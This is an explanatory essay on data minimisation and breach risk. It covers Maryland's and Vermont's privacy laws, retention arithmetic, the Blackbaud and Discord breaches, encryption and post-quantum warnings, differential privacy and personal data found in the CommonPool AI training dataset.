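Byte Back's *Maryland Legislature Passes Consumer Data Privacy Bill* (2024) traces both limits to the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a federal bill that Congress never passed. Most states instead require data to be adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary for the purposes the company has disclosed, so a company that wants more data can disclose more purposes. The GDPR allows companies some of the same freedom, but it also requires a legal ground for each purpose.

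### A shopping app that wants location

Suppose an app sells and delivers shoes. Its owner also wants to track customers' phones to send them offers when they pass a shop and to charge advertisers more. Most states treat precise location as sensitive data and require the user's consent, which the app can request in a pop-up.

| What the app wants | Usual state law | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery address | Allowed | Allowed |
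| Constant precise location, for advertising | Allowed if the company discloses it and the user consents | Forbidden, even with consent |
| One location reading, when the user asks for the nearest shop | Allowed with consent | Probably allowed |
| Keeping that reading for later analysis | Allowed if a disclosed purpose needs it | Hard to justify |
| Selling the location history | Usually allowed with consent | Forbidden |

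The third row is marked only "probably" because the user could type in a postcode instead, so a strict regulator might conclude that the app did not need the phone's location.

If thieves copied both companies' databases, the Maryland company's would contain addresses and orders, while the other company's might also show where each customer sleeps, worships and sees a doctor. Customers would be better off in Maryland whether they never read the pop-up or read it carefully and agreed.

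A company could try to avoid Maryland's limit by redefining its product. It might advertise the app as a guide to nearby bargains and argue that everyone who downloads it has requested location-based offers. Crude versions of this argument should fail under the reasonable-consumer test, but the outcome is less clear if the location feature is popular and prominent.

### What the act leaves out

The act would have done little about the thefts from Canvas, OPM and Equifax. It does not apply to the federal government, which includes OPM. It exempts data regulated by the federal law on school records, which probably includes most of what students put on Canvas. It also exempts activities regulated by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which are the core of Equifax's business. Many financial companies, medical records under HIPAA and data about employees are exempt too.

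Most of the categories on the list of sensitive data could expose a person to discrimination or embarrassment. The list was not designed with theft in mind, and it leaves driver's licence, passport and bank account numbers and passwords as ordinary data, although a fraudster would want these most.

The act also sets no general time limit on keeping ordinary data. A shop that properly collected an address in 2026 could still have it in 2040 if its disclosed purposes were broad enough and the customer never asked for deletion. Sensitive data are better protected because the act counts storage as processing, so the collector has no clear right to keep them once the requested service no longer strictly requires them.

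### One attorney to enforce it

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Fines go up to $10,000 per violation and $25,000 per repeat violation. For violations up to 1 April 2027, the attorney general may first give a company at least 60 days to correct the problem. A separate clause delayed at least part of the act's effect on data processing until April 2026.

Legislators provided no extra staff or money. According to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *OAG Privacy Legislation Enforcement Status Report* (2025), the office had one attorney with the expertise for privacy investigations, who could work on them only part-time, and no technologists. It had asked for four more people, which it considered the minimum. Connecticut has six attorneys and a technical expert for similar work. Maryland's office expected to make few or no checks on its own initiative, which is a serious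 weakness for this kind of rule. Victims of a breach eventually receive letters, but customers get no sign that a company is collecting too much, so few complain.

In August 2026, the immigrant rights group We Are CASA and 11 other organisations asked Maryland's attorney general to investigate companies they accuse of selling location data to the police or personal data to immigration authorities. *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that two of the companies, Penlink and Thomson Reuters, denied breaking the law and that the attorney general's office declined to comment. The article mentions no case that the state had brought under the act.

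The complaint relies partly on newer rules. The Maryland General Assembly's *Data Privacy* bill, an amendment in force since July 2026, bars companies from knowingly selling personal data to some agencies involved in civil immigration enforcement. The definition of precise location, which mentioned only the consumer in the 2024 text, now also covers phones and vehicles. That makes it harder for a company with licence plate cameras to argue that it tracks cars and not people.

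Other proposals have not become law so far. The Maryland General Assembly's bill *State Government* (2026) would have set up a data protection division under the attorney general. It reached the House and was last recorded in the rules committee. In Congress, the proposed SECURE Data Act would override Maryland's law altogether. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Opposes Federal Legislation That Would Weaken State Privacy Protections* (2026) describes a joint letter against it from 18 attorneys general and state agencies.

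### Vermont's two bills

In 2024 Vermont's legislature passed a bill with Maryland-style limits on collection, a ban on selling sensitive data and a limited right for consumers to sue. The House vote was 139 to 3, according to The Record's *Vermont governor rejects state's tough data privacy bill*. Governor Phil Scott vetoed the bill, saying it would make Vermont "a national outlier" and hostile to business, Rathke reported in *Vermont governor vetoes data privacy bill*. The legislature tried to override the veto and failed. The right to sue was also unusual, so the veto does not prove that the limits on collection would have failed by themselves.

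Still, the law that Scott signed on 16 June 2026 contains neither. Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) explains that the law limits collection to what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" for the purposes the company disclosed. Connecticut adopted the same formula in 2025. The formula uses the same adjectives as Maryland's, but the company still chooses the purposes. Vermont's list of sensitive data is better suited to the risk of theft than Maryland's, since it includes government identification numbers and some financial account details. The law takes effect in 2028. EPIC and Consumer Reports had urged legislators to vote against the bill because they hoped for a stronger one, according to EPIC's *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026).

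Vermont is the 23rd state with a general privacy law. LaCasse notes in *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law* that Alabama, Louisiana and Oklahoma also passed one in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum names only Maryland and California as states whose limits on collection go beyond disclosed purposes.

Maryland's ban on sales has spread further than its limit on collection. Joffe-Block lists New Jersey, Virginia, Oregon and Connecticut among the states that recently banned the sale of some sensitive data, including location. Many companies can probably stop selling such data more easily than they can stop collecting it. But a ban on sales does not reduce the amount of data a company holds that thieves could copy.

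### Seven million records or two million

"Data that doesn't exist can't be compromised," Solove and Hartzog write. How much a firm gains from deletion depends on how fast data arrive and how long they stay. If it gains r records a year and keeps each for T years, it ends up holding r × T records. If thieves take the whole database with probability p in any year, the expected number of stolen records per year is

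p × r × T

A firm that gains a million customers' records a year can lose seven million at once if it keeps them for seven years, but only two million if it keeps them for two, whatever the chance of theft. The other columns assume a 2% yearly risk of theft, and the last uses the formula for repeated years from the discussion of breach counts.

| Records kept for | Most a thief can take at once | Expected number stolen per year | Chance that thieves take a given record before deletion |
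|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 7 million | 140,000 | 13% |
| 2 years | 2 million | 40,000 | 4% |

The firm would have to cut its yearly risk of theft from 2% to about 0.6% to get the same reduction in expected loss from security alone. Nobody could confirm that it had, because the firm would probably go several years without a theft at either level of risk. An auditor can check a two-year limit on keeping records, however, by searching the database for older ones.

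The example overstates the benefit of deletion a little because a firm has to keep its current customers' files. If customers stay for three years on average and the retention period starts when they leave, the firm holds ten million records under the seven-year rule and five million under the two-year rule. Deletion then halves the loss instead of cutting it by more than two-thirds. The firm also has to delete the old records from its backups and its vendors' copies, or a thief may find them there.

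Limits on collection reduce r instead of T, and would leave some companies with little to collect. Solove and Hartzog describe BlueKai, an advertising company owned by Oracle that tracked people's web browsing and exposed billions of records on a server with no password. Maryland's act lets a company collect data only when a person has requested a service from it. Most people in BlueKai's records had probably never heard of the company, so they could hardly have requested a service from it.

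### Why companies keep data anyway

In his 2016 essay *Data Is a Toxic Asset*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that stored personal data are dangerous because many people want them, they are hard to secure and a theft does great damage. He thought companies don't delete them voluntarily partly because they believe the hype about big data and partly because they underestimate the danger. He also noted that a start-up that will run out of money unless it grows quickly may understand the risk and take it because it has little to lose, in which case better information would not change its decision.

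The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar gave a more general explanation in *Data Pollution* (2019). Data, like a factory's smoke, can harm people who had no part in the transaction. Ben-Shahar focused mainly on harm to the public, such as the manipulation of elections, which no individual's consent can excuse. The relatives named in OPM's files are an example involving data theft. Contracts and lawsuits did little to control industrial pollution, so Ben-Shahar proposed adapting the tools of environmental law to data: limits on production, taxes and liability for spills.

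A firm's customers also bear much of the harm from a data theft. Suppose an old record is worth 20 cents a year to the firm, the yearly risk of theft is 2%, and a theft does $20 of harm to the person in the record. The expected harm is 40 cents a year, so deletion would be better overall. But Equifax's settlement was worth at most about $4.80 for each person affected. A firm that expected to pay that much after a theft would put its expected loss at about 10 cents a year and keep the record.

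The $20 figure is invented, and a breach also costs a firm money through repairs and lost business. Still, the arithmetic explains why a company can regret a breach even if keeping the data was the right decision for its shareholders. A tax of 30 cents a year on each record would reverse that decision, as would a rule against keeping the data. A company could pay the tax to keep unusually valuable data, but someone would have to estimate the harm for each type of record. Maryland's limit avoids that calculation but requires officials to judge what data each product needs.

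### Blackbaud and the charge of keeping data too long

In February 2024 the FTC treated Blackbaud's long retention of data as an offence in its own right. Blackbaud sells donor-management software to charities, schools and hospitals. In February 2020 an intruder logged in with a customer's password and went unnoticed for more than three months, copying data on millions of people. Blackbaud paid the thief 24 bitcoin for a promise to delete the data, but the FTC said the company had never been able to verify the deletion.

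The files included data from former customers and from organisations that had only considered becoming customers. The FTC alleged that Blackbaud had kept such data for years longer than necessary and had not enforced its own retention policy. It charged this separately from the company's weak security, and its chair, Lina Khan, said the agency had never before brought a stand-alone unfairness charge over a failure to limit retention.

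The charge matters because the United States has no general federal privacy law limiting how long companies keep data. The FTC relied instead on its long-standing power against unfair practices, which covers substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Keeping former customers' data fit that test well, because a donor had no way to know that a charity's former software supplier still had a file on them, and keeping the file benefited hardly anyone.

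Under the settlement, Blackbaud had to delete data it no longer needed and follow a schedule stating why it kept each kind of data and when it would delete it. The FTC imposed no fine, although Blackbaud had already agreed to pay $49.5 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the FTC's theory. The agency acted only after a theft. The charge would be much harder to bring against a company that could name a plausible use for its old files.

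### Research, fraud and tests for bias

The main difficulty for a minimisation rule is that some data turn out to be valuable for reasons nobody foresaw. Tene, in *Privacy Law's Midlife Crisis*, warned that rigid insistence on consent and purpose limits can "impede data driven breakthroughs". In medicine, for example, researchers linked the painkiller Vioxx to heart disease using the records of about 1.4 million patients of the health organisation Kaiser Permanente, which doctors had made to treat people. AI developers make a similar argument about training data.

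Maryland's act would not have prevented the Vioxx study, because it leaves medical records to HIPAA and exempts research under the federal rules on human subjects. The objection is more relevant to a shop or an app whose data might one day interest an economist. A firm with seven million records could often serve that research by keeping a random 1% of them, without names. From that sample, a researcher could estimate how many customers share a fairly common trait, say one in ten, to within about 0.2 percentage points. But an event that affects one person in 100,000 would appear about 70 times in the full file and probably once or not at all in the sample. Anyone who wants to keep the full file should be able to name the rare event they are looking for.

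Fraud detection is a more immediate need, since a bank or shop recognises an odd payment by comparing it with earlier ones. Maryland exempts work against fraud and security incidents, but the company must prove that it qualifies and that it uses no more data than necessary. Without these requirements, the exemption could cover almost anything, because nearly any fact about a customer might help catch an impostor.

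Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, charged users $19 to remove all their information. Canadian and Australian regulators reported in 2016 that the site had kept some of it for another 12 months, in case a customer dishonestly disputed a card payment. The precaution was reasonable, but in 2015 hackers published the site's data, after which some users lost their jobs or marriages and some killed themselves. The company could have kept a payment reference to contest disputed charges and deleted the profile.

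Testing for bias conflicts with minimisation, because a company can't easily tell whether its software treats Black applicants worse if it doesn't know who is Black. The Maryland General Assembly partly addressed this problem with an exception for a company's "self-testing to prevent or mitigate unlawful discrimination", but the exception applies to the ban on discriminatory uses of data. The separate rule on sensitive data has no such exception, and knowing an applicant's race is not strictly necessary to provide the service the applicant requested. A company could argue that it needs the data to comply with anti-discrimination law, a purpose the act allows, but a cautious lawyer might advise against testing at all.

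That would be a bad result, but legislators could prevent it with a clearer exception. Vermont's law has a narrow exception for correcting bias in automated profiling. A bias test also needs far less than a permanent record of everyone's race. The company could ask a sample of applicants for their race and have an outside body hold the answers, then delete them after the test. The results may be skewed, since people who volunteer may differ from those who refuse. Of these objections, the need to test for bias is the strongest reason to collect sensitive data, though there is little reason to keep the data afterward.

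### Companies that already have the data

A limit on collecting new data may favour large companies that built up their files before the limit existed. If an online shop has ten years of purchase histories, a new competitor would have to predict what customers want from much less data. Maryland's limit has this weakness because it restricts the collection of ordinary data without requiring companies to delete what they already have.

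Some evidence suggests that privacy law can help big companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside technology suppliers that websites used before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. Websites cut their use of such suppliers by 15%, mostly by dropping small ones, and the market became 17% more concentrated. These effects had mostly faded by the end of the year, though they lasted longer in advertising. The study measured the effect of the whole regulation, so it can't isolate the effect of minimisation.

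A time limit on retention would treat the two shops more equally. If both had to delete purchase histories after two years, the older shop would lose eight years of records and the newcomer would lose nothing. Protecting competition is therefore a reason to prefer limits on T to limits on r, or at least to combine the two.

### When one stolen record is enough

Deletion helps only the people whose records the company has deleted. A shop that delivers parcels needs its customers' current addresses, and a breach could reveal one of them to a customer's violent former partner. Minimisation cannot remove that risk, so security still matters for the data the shop keeps.

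Many companies may also hold copies of the same data. In the earlier example of ten holders with a 2% yearly risk each, the chance of at least one theft in ten years was 87%. If one holder deletes its copy at the start, the chance falls only to 84%, so a company could reasonably conclude that its own restraint makes little difference to its customers. But if all ten deleted their copies after two years, the chance would fall to 33%. This is a good argument for a law that applies to all holders, because voluntary deletion by a few companies achieves little.

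The benefit of holding less data also depends on what thieves already have. If someone's Social Security number was in the stolen Equifax files, another theft of it does limited extra harm, because whoever holds those files can already use it. Holding less data helps most with information that has not yet leaked, such as next year's messages or a child's first school records.

### Discord and the law on age checks

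Governments sometimes require companies to find out more about their users. Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required sites that allow pornography and certain other harmful material to use "highly effective" checks to keep children away from it. British data protection law, which still closely follows the GDPR, requires the same sites to collect no more personal data than they need.

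Discord, a chat service, let British users prove their age with a face scan or an identity document. It said that documents would be deleted once the check was complete. But some users who disputed their assigned age sent documents to customer support, where an outside vendor's staff reviewed them. In October 2025 Discord announced that an intruder had broken into the support system and might have seen the identity documents of about 70,000 users worldwide. The attackers claimed to have more than 2 million images. Discord called the claims inflated and refused to pay.

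The British law was only part of the cause. Discord also has its own minimum age, and it handled appeals from other countries. The law doesn't require sites to ask for a passport, and the regulator, Ofcom, accepts other methods, including face scans that estimate age and checks with a bank or mobile phone company. But a method that estimates age will misjudge some adults, who then need another way to prove their age, and a document is the obvious choice. Documents from these exceptional cases accumulated, although Discord had planned for deletion in ordinary cases.

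Maryland's act creates a milder version of the same conflict. It forbids targeted advertising to anyone under 18 if the company "knew or should have known" the person's age. A cautious company could ask everyone for proof of age, or it could avoid the need for proof by ending targeted advertising in Maryland.

A law that requires age checks can also limit what companies keep. Australia has barred children under 16 from having accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025. Platforms there may not make a government identity document the only way to prove age, and they must destroy information collected for the check after using it for that purpose. In a case like Discord's, support staff would have had to delete each passport image after deciding the appeal. An intruder could still have copied the documents in appeals awaiting a decision.

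## Encrypted data that is stolen now and may be read later

A company that has to keep passport images for a few days can encrypt them. A thief who copies the encrypted file without the key, a long secret number, can't use it to blackmail or impersonate anyone, so it hardly matters that nobody can enforce rules on how the thief uses it. This would be a good answer to the argument from theft if the encryption were sure to stay unbroken for as long as the copy exists.

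### How the law treats unreadable data

American legislators accepted this reasoning from the start. California's notification law of 2002 applied only to unencrypted data, and other states copied the exemption. Since 2017, companies have also had to notify Californians when a thief has probably taken the key along with the data. To qualify for the exemption, the encryption must use a method "generally accepted in the field of information security".

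The GDPR sets separate thresholds for telling the authority about a breach and for telling the people affected. Under Article 33, a collector must report a breach to the authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under Article 34, the collector must also tell the people affected if the risk is high, unless it had made the data unintelligible to outsiders, for example by encryption. Even then, the authority can order the collector to tell them.

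These exemptions give companies a reason to encrypt and spare people letters about files that nobody can open. But *Encryption and the loss of patient data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) found that American hospitals with encryption software did not have fewer publicised data losses, and had more from fraud and missing equipment, possibly because staff took less care of computers they thought were safe. Encryption also does little against an intruder with a valid login, as the OPM theft showed.

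### The cipher and the methods that protect its key

Most encrypted files depend on a cipher such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which uses the same key to scramble data and to restore them. That suits a clinic encrypting its own disk. But when a patient's phone connects to the clinic's server, the two have to agree on a key while others may be listening. Public-key methods solve this problem. With elliptic curves, one family of such methods, the steps are roughly these:

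1. The phone and the server each pick a secret random number.
2. Each calculates a public value from its number and sends the value openly. The calculation is easy, but working back to the secret number should be impossibly slow.
3. Each combines its own secret number with the other's public value. Both get the same result, which an eavesdropper can't feasibly calculate from the public values.
4. They turn the result into an AES key and use it to scramble the medical record.

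RSA, an older public-key method, relies on the difficulty of factoring a number into the two large primes that were multiplied to make it. In older web connections, the phone picked a key, encrypted it with the server's public RSA key and sent it to the server.

An eavesdropper who records a connection gets the public values and the encrypted record. Anyone who later learns to reverse step 2, or to factor the server's RSA number, can recover the AES key without breaking AES.

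| What the thief copied | What keeps it secret | Would breaking RSA or elliptic curves open it? |
|---|---|---|
| An encrypted disk or database, with the key kept elsewhere | AES | No |
| Recorded web traffic or messages | The public-key method that set up the connection | Yes |
| A backup stored with its AES key, which the owner had scrambled with a public key | That public-key method | Yes |
| A password manager's vault | The customer's password | No, but guessing the password would |

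The last row describes a theft in 2022, when thieves copied backups of customers' vaults from the password manager LastPass. The key to each vault came from a password the customer had chosen, so the thieves could test guesses on their own computers for as long as they liked. American investigators later linked a cryptocurrency theft of about $150 million in January 2024 to the stolen vaults.

A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, but nobody is known to have built one. The best known quantum attack on AES is much weaker and would leave a 256-bit key about as strong as a 128-bit key is now. Post-quantum cryptography therefore mainly replaces the public-key methods with ones based on mathematical problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

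### The warnings of 2 December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, urged owners and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. In a joint statement with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office, the NSA said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the guidance a few hours later, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries*.

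The agencies did not say which methods the discoveries affected, so outsiders looked for clues in the NSA's technical advice, which lists several methods that operators should look for in their systems. The list includes every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521, but does not include RSA. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) infers from this, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Firefox, Chrome, Signal and WhatsApp used such a curve by default for years.

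Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already called for P-384 or for RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the agency might have written the same list without any new attack. Hurst suspects the simpler explanation is that AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows how long it takes to replace its own equipment.

Evidence from the next two days makes Valsorda's reading more likely. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) cites an unnamed "reliable source" who said that P-256, a common 256-bit curve, was broken.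 Cryptographers call a method broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet attack it in practice.

Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, calculates how much a rumoured attack would weaken elliptic-curve encryption. A method has x bits of security if breaking it takes as much computation as breaking AES with an x-bit key, so each extra bit doubles the work. An elliptic curve with N-bit keys was thought to have N/2 bits of security, but the rumoured attack would reduce that to N/3. A 256-bit curve would drop from 128 bits to about 85, so breaking it would take roughly 2⁴³, or nine trillion, times less computation. Cook estimates that the energy for the attack would cost around $100 million, with a range from $10 million to $1 billion. P-384, a 384-bit curve, would still have 128 bits of security.

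The rumours may be wrong. Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), reasons that the NSA would be unlikely to still accept RSA if AI had made progress on factoring. But Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, blames the government's secrecy for the confusion and calls panic an expensive way to upgrade computer systems. Prince defended the secrecy, saying that researchers were giving the industry time to act before the techniques became public. That time helps protect future traffic, but not data that somebody has already recorded.

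RSA also had a setback in September, due to better engineering rather than new mathematics. Since 2020, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had been 829 bits long. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September. Both had AI agents adapt existing software to run on graphics chips, and both used idle machines. Weis said that many organisations with large data centres could now break 1,024-bit keys.

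The work needed to factor a number n with the best published method grows roughly as

exp(1.923 · (ln n)^(1/3) · (ln ln n)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number takes about a billion times as much as a 1,024-bit one. Websites now use at least 2,048 bits, but many still used 1,024 in 2010. In the older kind of RSA connection, one key protected all of a server's traffic, often for a year or more. Anyone who recorded that traffic in 2010 could now read all of it by factoring one number.

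### How long a secret has to last

The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the timing problem to one inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years until the collector has moved to a new method, and z the number of years until somebody can break the old one. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z

The last data sent with the old encryption method go out in year y and must stay secret until year x + y. If someone breaks the method before then, anyone who recorded the data can read them while they still need to be secret.

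The migration time, y, is partly a policy choice. Britain wants its highest-priority systems migrated by the end of 2030. Accounts of the American deadline differ. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, gives 2030 for all federal systems, while Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, give 2035, with earlier dates for the most important systems. The table's four-year migration time is an assumption, as are its other figures.

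| Data sent over the internet | Years it must stay secret (x) | x + y | If the method breaks in 5 years | If it breaks in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card number | 3 | 7 | Exposed | Safe |
| Clearance form of a 30-year-old | 30 | 34 | Exposed | Exposed |
| Psychiatric record of a 20-year-old | 60 | 64 | Exposed | Exposed |

"Exposed" means that at least some of the data would be readable too early. A card number sent today would expire before a break in five years, but one sent just before the migration ended would still be valid. The clearance form would be exposed even if sent today. If the method breaks in 15 years, an eavesdropper can read the form for the last 15 of the 30 years it should have stayed secret.

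Faster migration reduces y, but x (30) would exceed z (15) even if y were zero. Migration protects only data that have not yet been copied. Hurst writes that whoever recorded today's traffic "will still have their copy" after both ends upgrade. For a copy taken s years ago, y no longer matters, and the data are exposed if x − s > z. A clearance form copied ten years ago must stay secret for another 20 years, so it would also be exposed if the encryption were broken in 15 years.

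A practical break rarely affects everyone at once, so z also depends on the target. If reading one connection costs $100 million, a state might pay that for a minister's messages but not for a patient's records. Modern systems usually create new keys for each connection, so an attacker who had to pay that much for every key could not read traffic in bulk. But attacks tend to get cheaper, and an attacker can keep recorded traffic until they do.

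Bellovin's main caution is that most people, unlike the NSA, don't have secrets to keep for 75 years. He doesn't much mind if somebody reads his Amazon purchase history in 2101. That is sensible for purchases. Whitehouse likewise expects the newly discovered threat to remain a national security matter rather than a criminal one. Gangs like ShinyHunters don't need to record encrypted traffic while they can copy readable databases. But the people in clearance files are a national security target, and some medical facts matter for a lifetime or longer, since a genome also reveals things about the patient's children.

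The new methods could also fail. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. TechSpot notes that the attack beats existing ones only at key sizes much larger than those in use, and Anthropic still recommends both standards. A hybrid connection is a sensible precaution because an eavesdropper would have to break both an elliptic curve and a post-quantum method.

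### What happens to the exemption

The legal exemptions for encrypted data depend on whether a copy is readable when the thief takes it. Suppose a thief steals a clinic's encrypted backup in 2026. The stolen file also contains the backup's AES key, encrypted with an elliptic-curve method that still counts as generally accepted, so the clinic lawfully tells none of its patients. If someone publishes a practical attack on the curve in 2036, anyone who kept the file can recover the key and read the records.

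California's law would probably not make the clinic go back and tell the patients. Its rule on keys covers a thief who obtains the key, and it is unclear whether calculating the key ten years later counts. European authorities, in joint guidelines, tell collectors to reassess the risk if a key later leaks or somebody finds a weakness in the encryption software. Article 33 also requires collectors to record every breach, including those they did not report. The clinic would therefore know which backup it had lost, but it might no longer have the patients' addresses, because storage limitation may have required it to delete them.

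Recorded traffic is an even harder case, because an eavesdropper who taps a cable leaves no trace in the clinic's systems. The clinic therefore has no breach to report and needs no exemption.

These problems don't justify abolishing the exemption. Legislators could keep it for cases such as a stolen disk encrypted with AES whose key was stored elsewhere, since the data remain safe and a letter would only worry people. For data that stay sensitive for a long time and are protected by a public-key method, they could require the collector to keep a way to reach the people affected and notify them if that method is broken. The notice would have limited value, because patients can't change a diagnosis as they would a password. Clinics can protect patients more by sending fewer sensitive records.

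### Systems without a readable central copy

With end-to-end encryption, only the participants' devices hold the keys, so the company's server relays messages it can't decrypt. If Canvas had worked this way, ShinyHunters would still have got names and course enrolments, but the messages between students and teachers would have been unreadable.

With that protection, schools could not have searched messages when investigating bullying unless someone in the conversation handed them over, and a student who lost both a phone and the recovery key would have lost the messages too. End-to-end encryption also uses public-key methods to agree on keys, so an attacker could record messages and decrypt them later. Signal added a post-quantum method in 2023 and Apple added one to iMessage in 2024, but these don't protect messages that someone recorded earlier.

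Companies can also process data on the user's device and receive only the result, or nothing. Many phones check fingerprints this way, comparing each touch with a stored pattern that never leaves the phone. A thief would have to break into millions of phones to match the 5.6 million fingerprints that intruders took from OPM in one theft. An age check could also run on the phone and send the website only a yes or no, so Discord would have held fewer documents that could be stolen.

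The website would then have to trust an answer from a device the user controls, and some users would tamper with it. Phones have less computing power than data centres, and a bank can't spot a fraud ring without comparing many customers' payments in one place. Data can also be stolen from people's devices on a large scale, as the stolen data that Farnsworth Intelligence sells show.

Differential privacy is meant for statistics. It adds random noise so that the result hardly depends on whether any one person's data are included. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's record, a method M satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible results S,

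P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. Whether the noise helps after a theft depends on where it is added. The US Census Bureau added noise to the tables it published from the 2020 census but kept the original answers, so a thief who reached those answers would see them without the noise. A data collector can avoid holding readable answers only if each person's device adds the noise before sending anything.

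Suppose an app asks 10,000 people whether they have ever been treated for addiction. Each phone sends the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4, which gives an ε of about 1.1. If 30% of the answers received are "yes", the researcher can estimate the true share as (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 10%. Someone who steals the answers learns little about any one person, since only a quarter of the people marked "yes" had been treated.

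The estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.3 if everyone had answered truthfully, so the researcher would need about nine times as many people for the same precision. The protection also weakens if the phone adds fresh noise to the same question every week, because a thief can average the answers. After ten weeks, the evidence about one person could favour "yes" by as much as 59,049 (3¹⁰) to one.

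For OPM's planned database of medical claims, noisy data from insurers could show how spending on a common drug was changing across 8 million people. But an investigator would need the actual claims to find a doctor who bills for visits that never took place.

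## The CommonPool dataset: personal data in AI training

Encryption helps data collectors keep outsiders away from their data, but it doesn't protect documents already on the open web. AI developers copy these documents by the billion to train image and language models.

In April 2023 researchers released DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion images with the captions websites had attached to them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports finding passports, credit cards and CVs in a sample of it. Nobody had to steal these documents, because websites had already published them, but neither those websites nor the people in the documents can control the copies.

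CommonPool's images come from snapshots of the web taken between 2014 and 2022 by Common Crawl, a non-profit archive. The compilers published a table of image addresses and captions, without the pictures themselves, and a program that fetches each picture from its original site. They meant the dataset for academic research and warned that it very probably contained sensitive data, but the table's licence permits commercial use.

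### Passports and CVs in a thousandth of the data

In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded the smallest version of CommonPool, a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of the whole. They used software to read the text inside images, then flagged likely personal data with a free detection tool and keyword searches. They checked the flagged images by eye because the tool often flagged random digits as identity numbers.

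They found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, Social Security numbers, passports and birth certificates, but give no total for these. One Social Security number was on a military document that an account in the holder's name had posted on social media. CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it. Another image showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

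The researchers counted CVs more systematically. A keyword search found 3,770 possible CVs, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Of these, 805 were legible CVs or cover letters of apparently real people. The researchers looked each person up online and confirmed 168 for whom a public profile or news report shared at least three details with the document. Scaling up from those 168, they estimate that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. That is a minimum, because many real people have no public profile. Scaling up from all 805 would give about 800,000.

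Of the 168 documents, 112 included a physical address. Some disclosed a disability, the applicant's race or the birth dates of their children. People put this information in a CV for employers to read, and most of these CVs were probably online before image generators and chatbots became popular.

The snapshots end in 2022, so most of the credit cards have probably expired and are no longer useful to a thief. But Social Security numbers don't expire, and a criminal could run the same free tools on the other 99.9% of the dataset.

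### The face filter

CommonPool's download program blurs every face that a detection tool has marked. The auditors checked for missed faces by running Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random samples. It found faces in 1,445 images where CommonPool's tool had found none. Of these images, 854 showed real people, and the rest were drawings or false alarms. At that rate, the full dataset contains 100 to 119 million images in which the program leaves real people's faces unblurred, plus any that both detectors missed.

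The tool found faces in about 25,000 of the 100,000 samples and missed only about one in thirty of the images that contained a face. Most of the missed faces were smaller than 400 square pixels (20 by 20, for example), which makes them hard to recognise. But of the 854 images it missed, 52 came with a name and 48 clearly showed a child under 13.

Blurring a face does not help much when the caption identifies the person. The auditors found 142 samples that contained someone's full name together with their sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, though some of these people were celebrities and many of the captions came from news articles. The download program also saves the metadata that cameras store in pictures. Of the location-tagged images the auditors checked, 28.6% gave exact coordinates.

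The compilers found that models trained on images with blurred faces performed about as well as models trained on the originals. This is a good argument for minimisation, since the faces added little to the tasks they tested. But the compilers could not make blurring compulsory, because users download the pictures themselves and can switch it off. The compilers could have dropped every image with a face from the table, but they would have lost about a quarter of the data.

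### Why nobody can recall the copies

By the time of the audit, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool and smaller subsets, 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024. The number of people with a copy must be smaller, since one user can download a dataset many times, but nobody has a list of those people.

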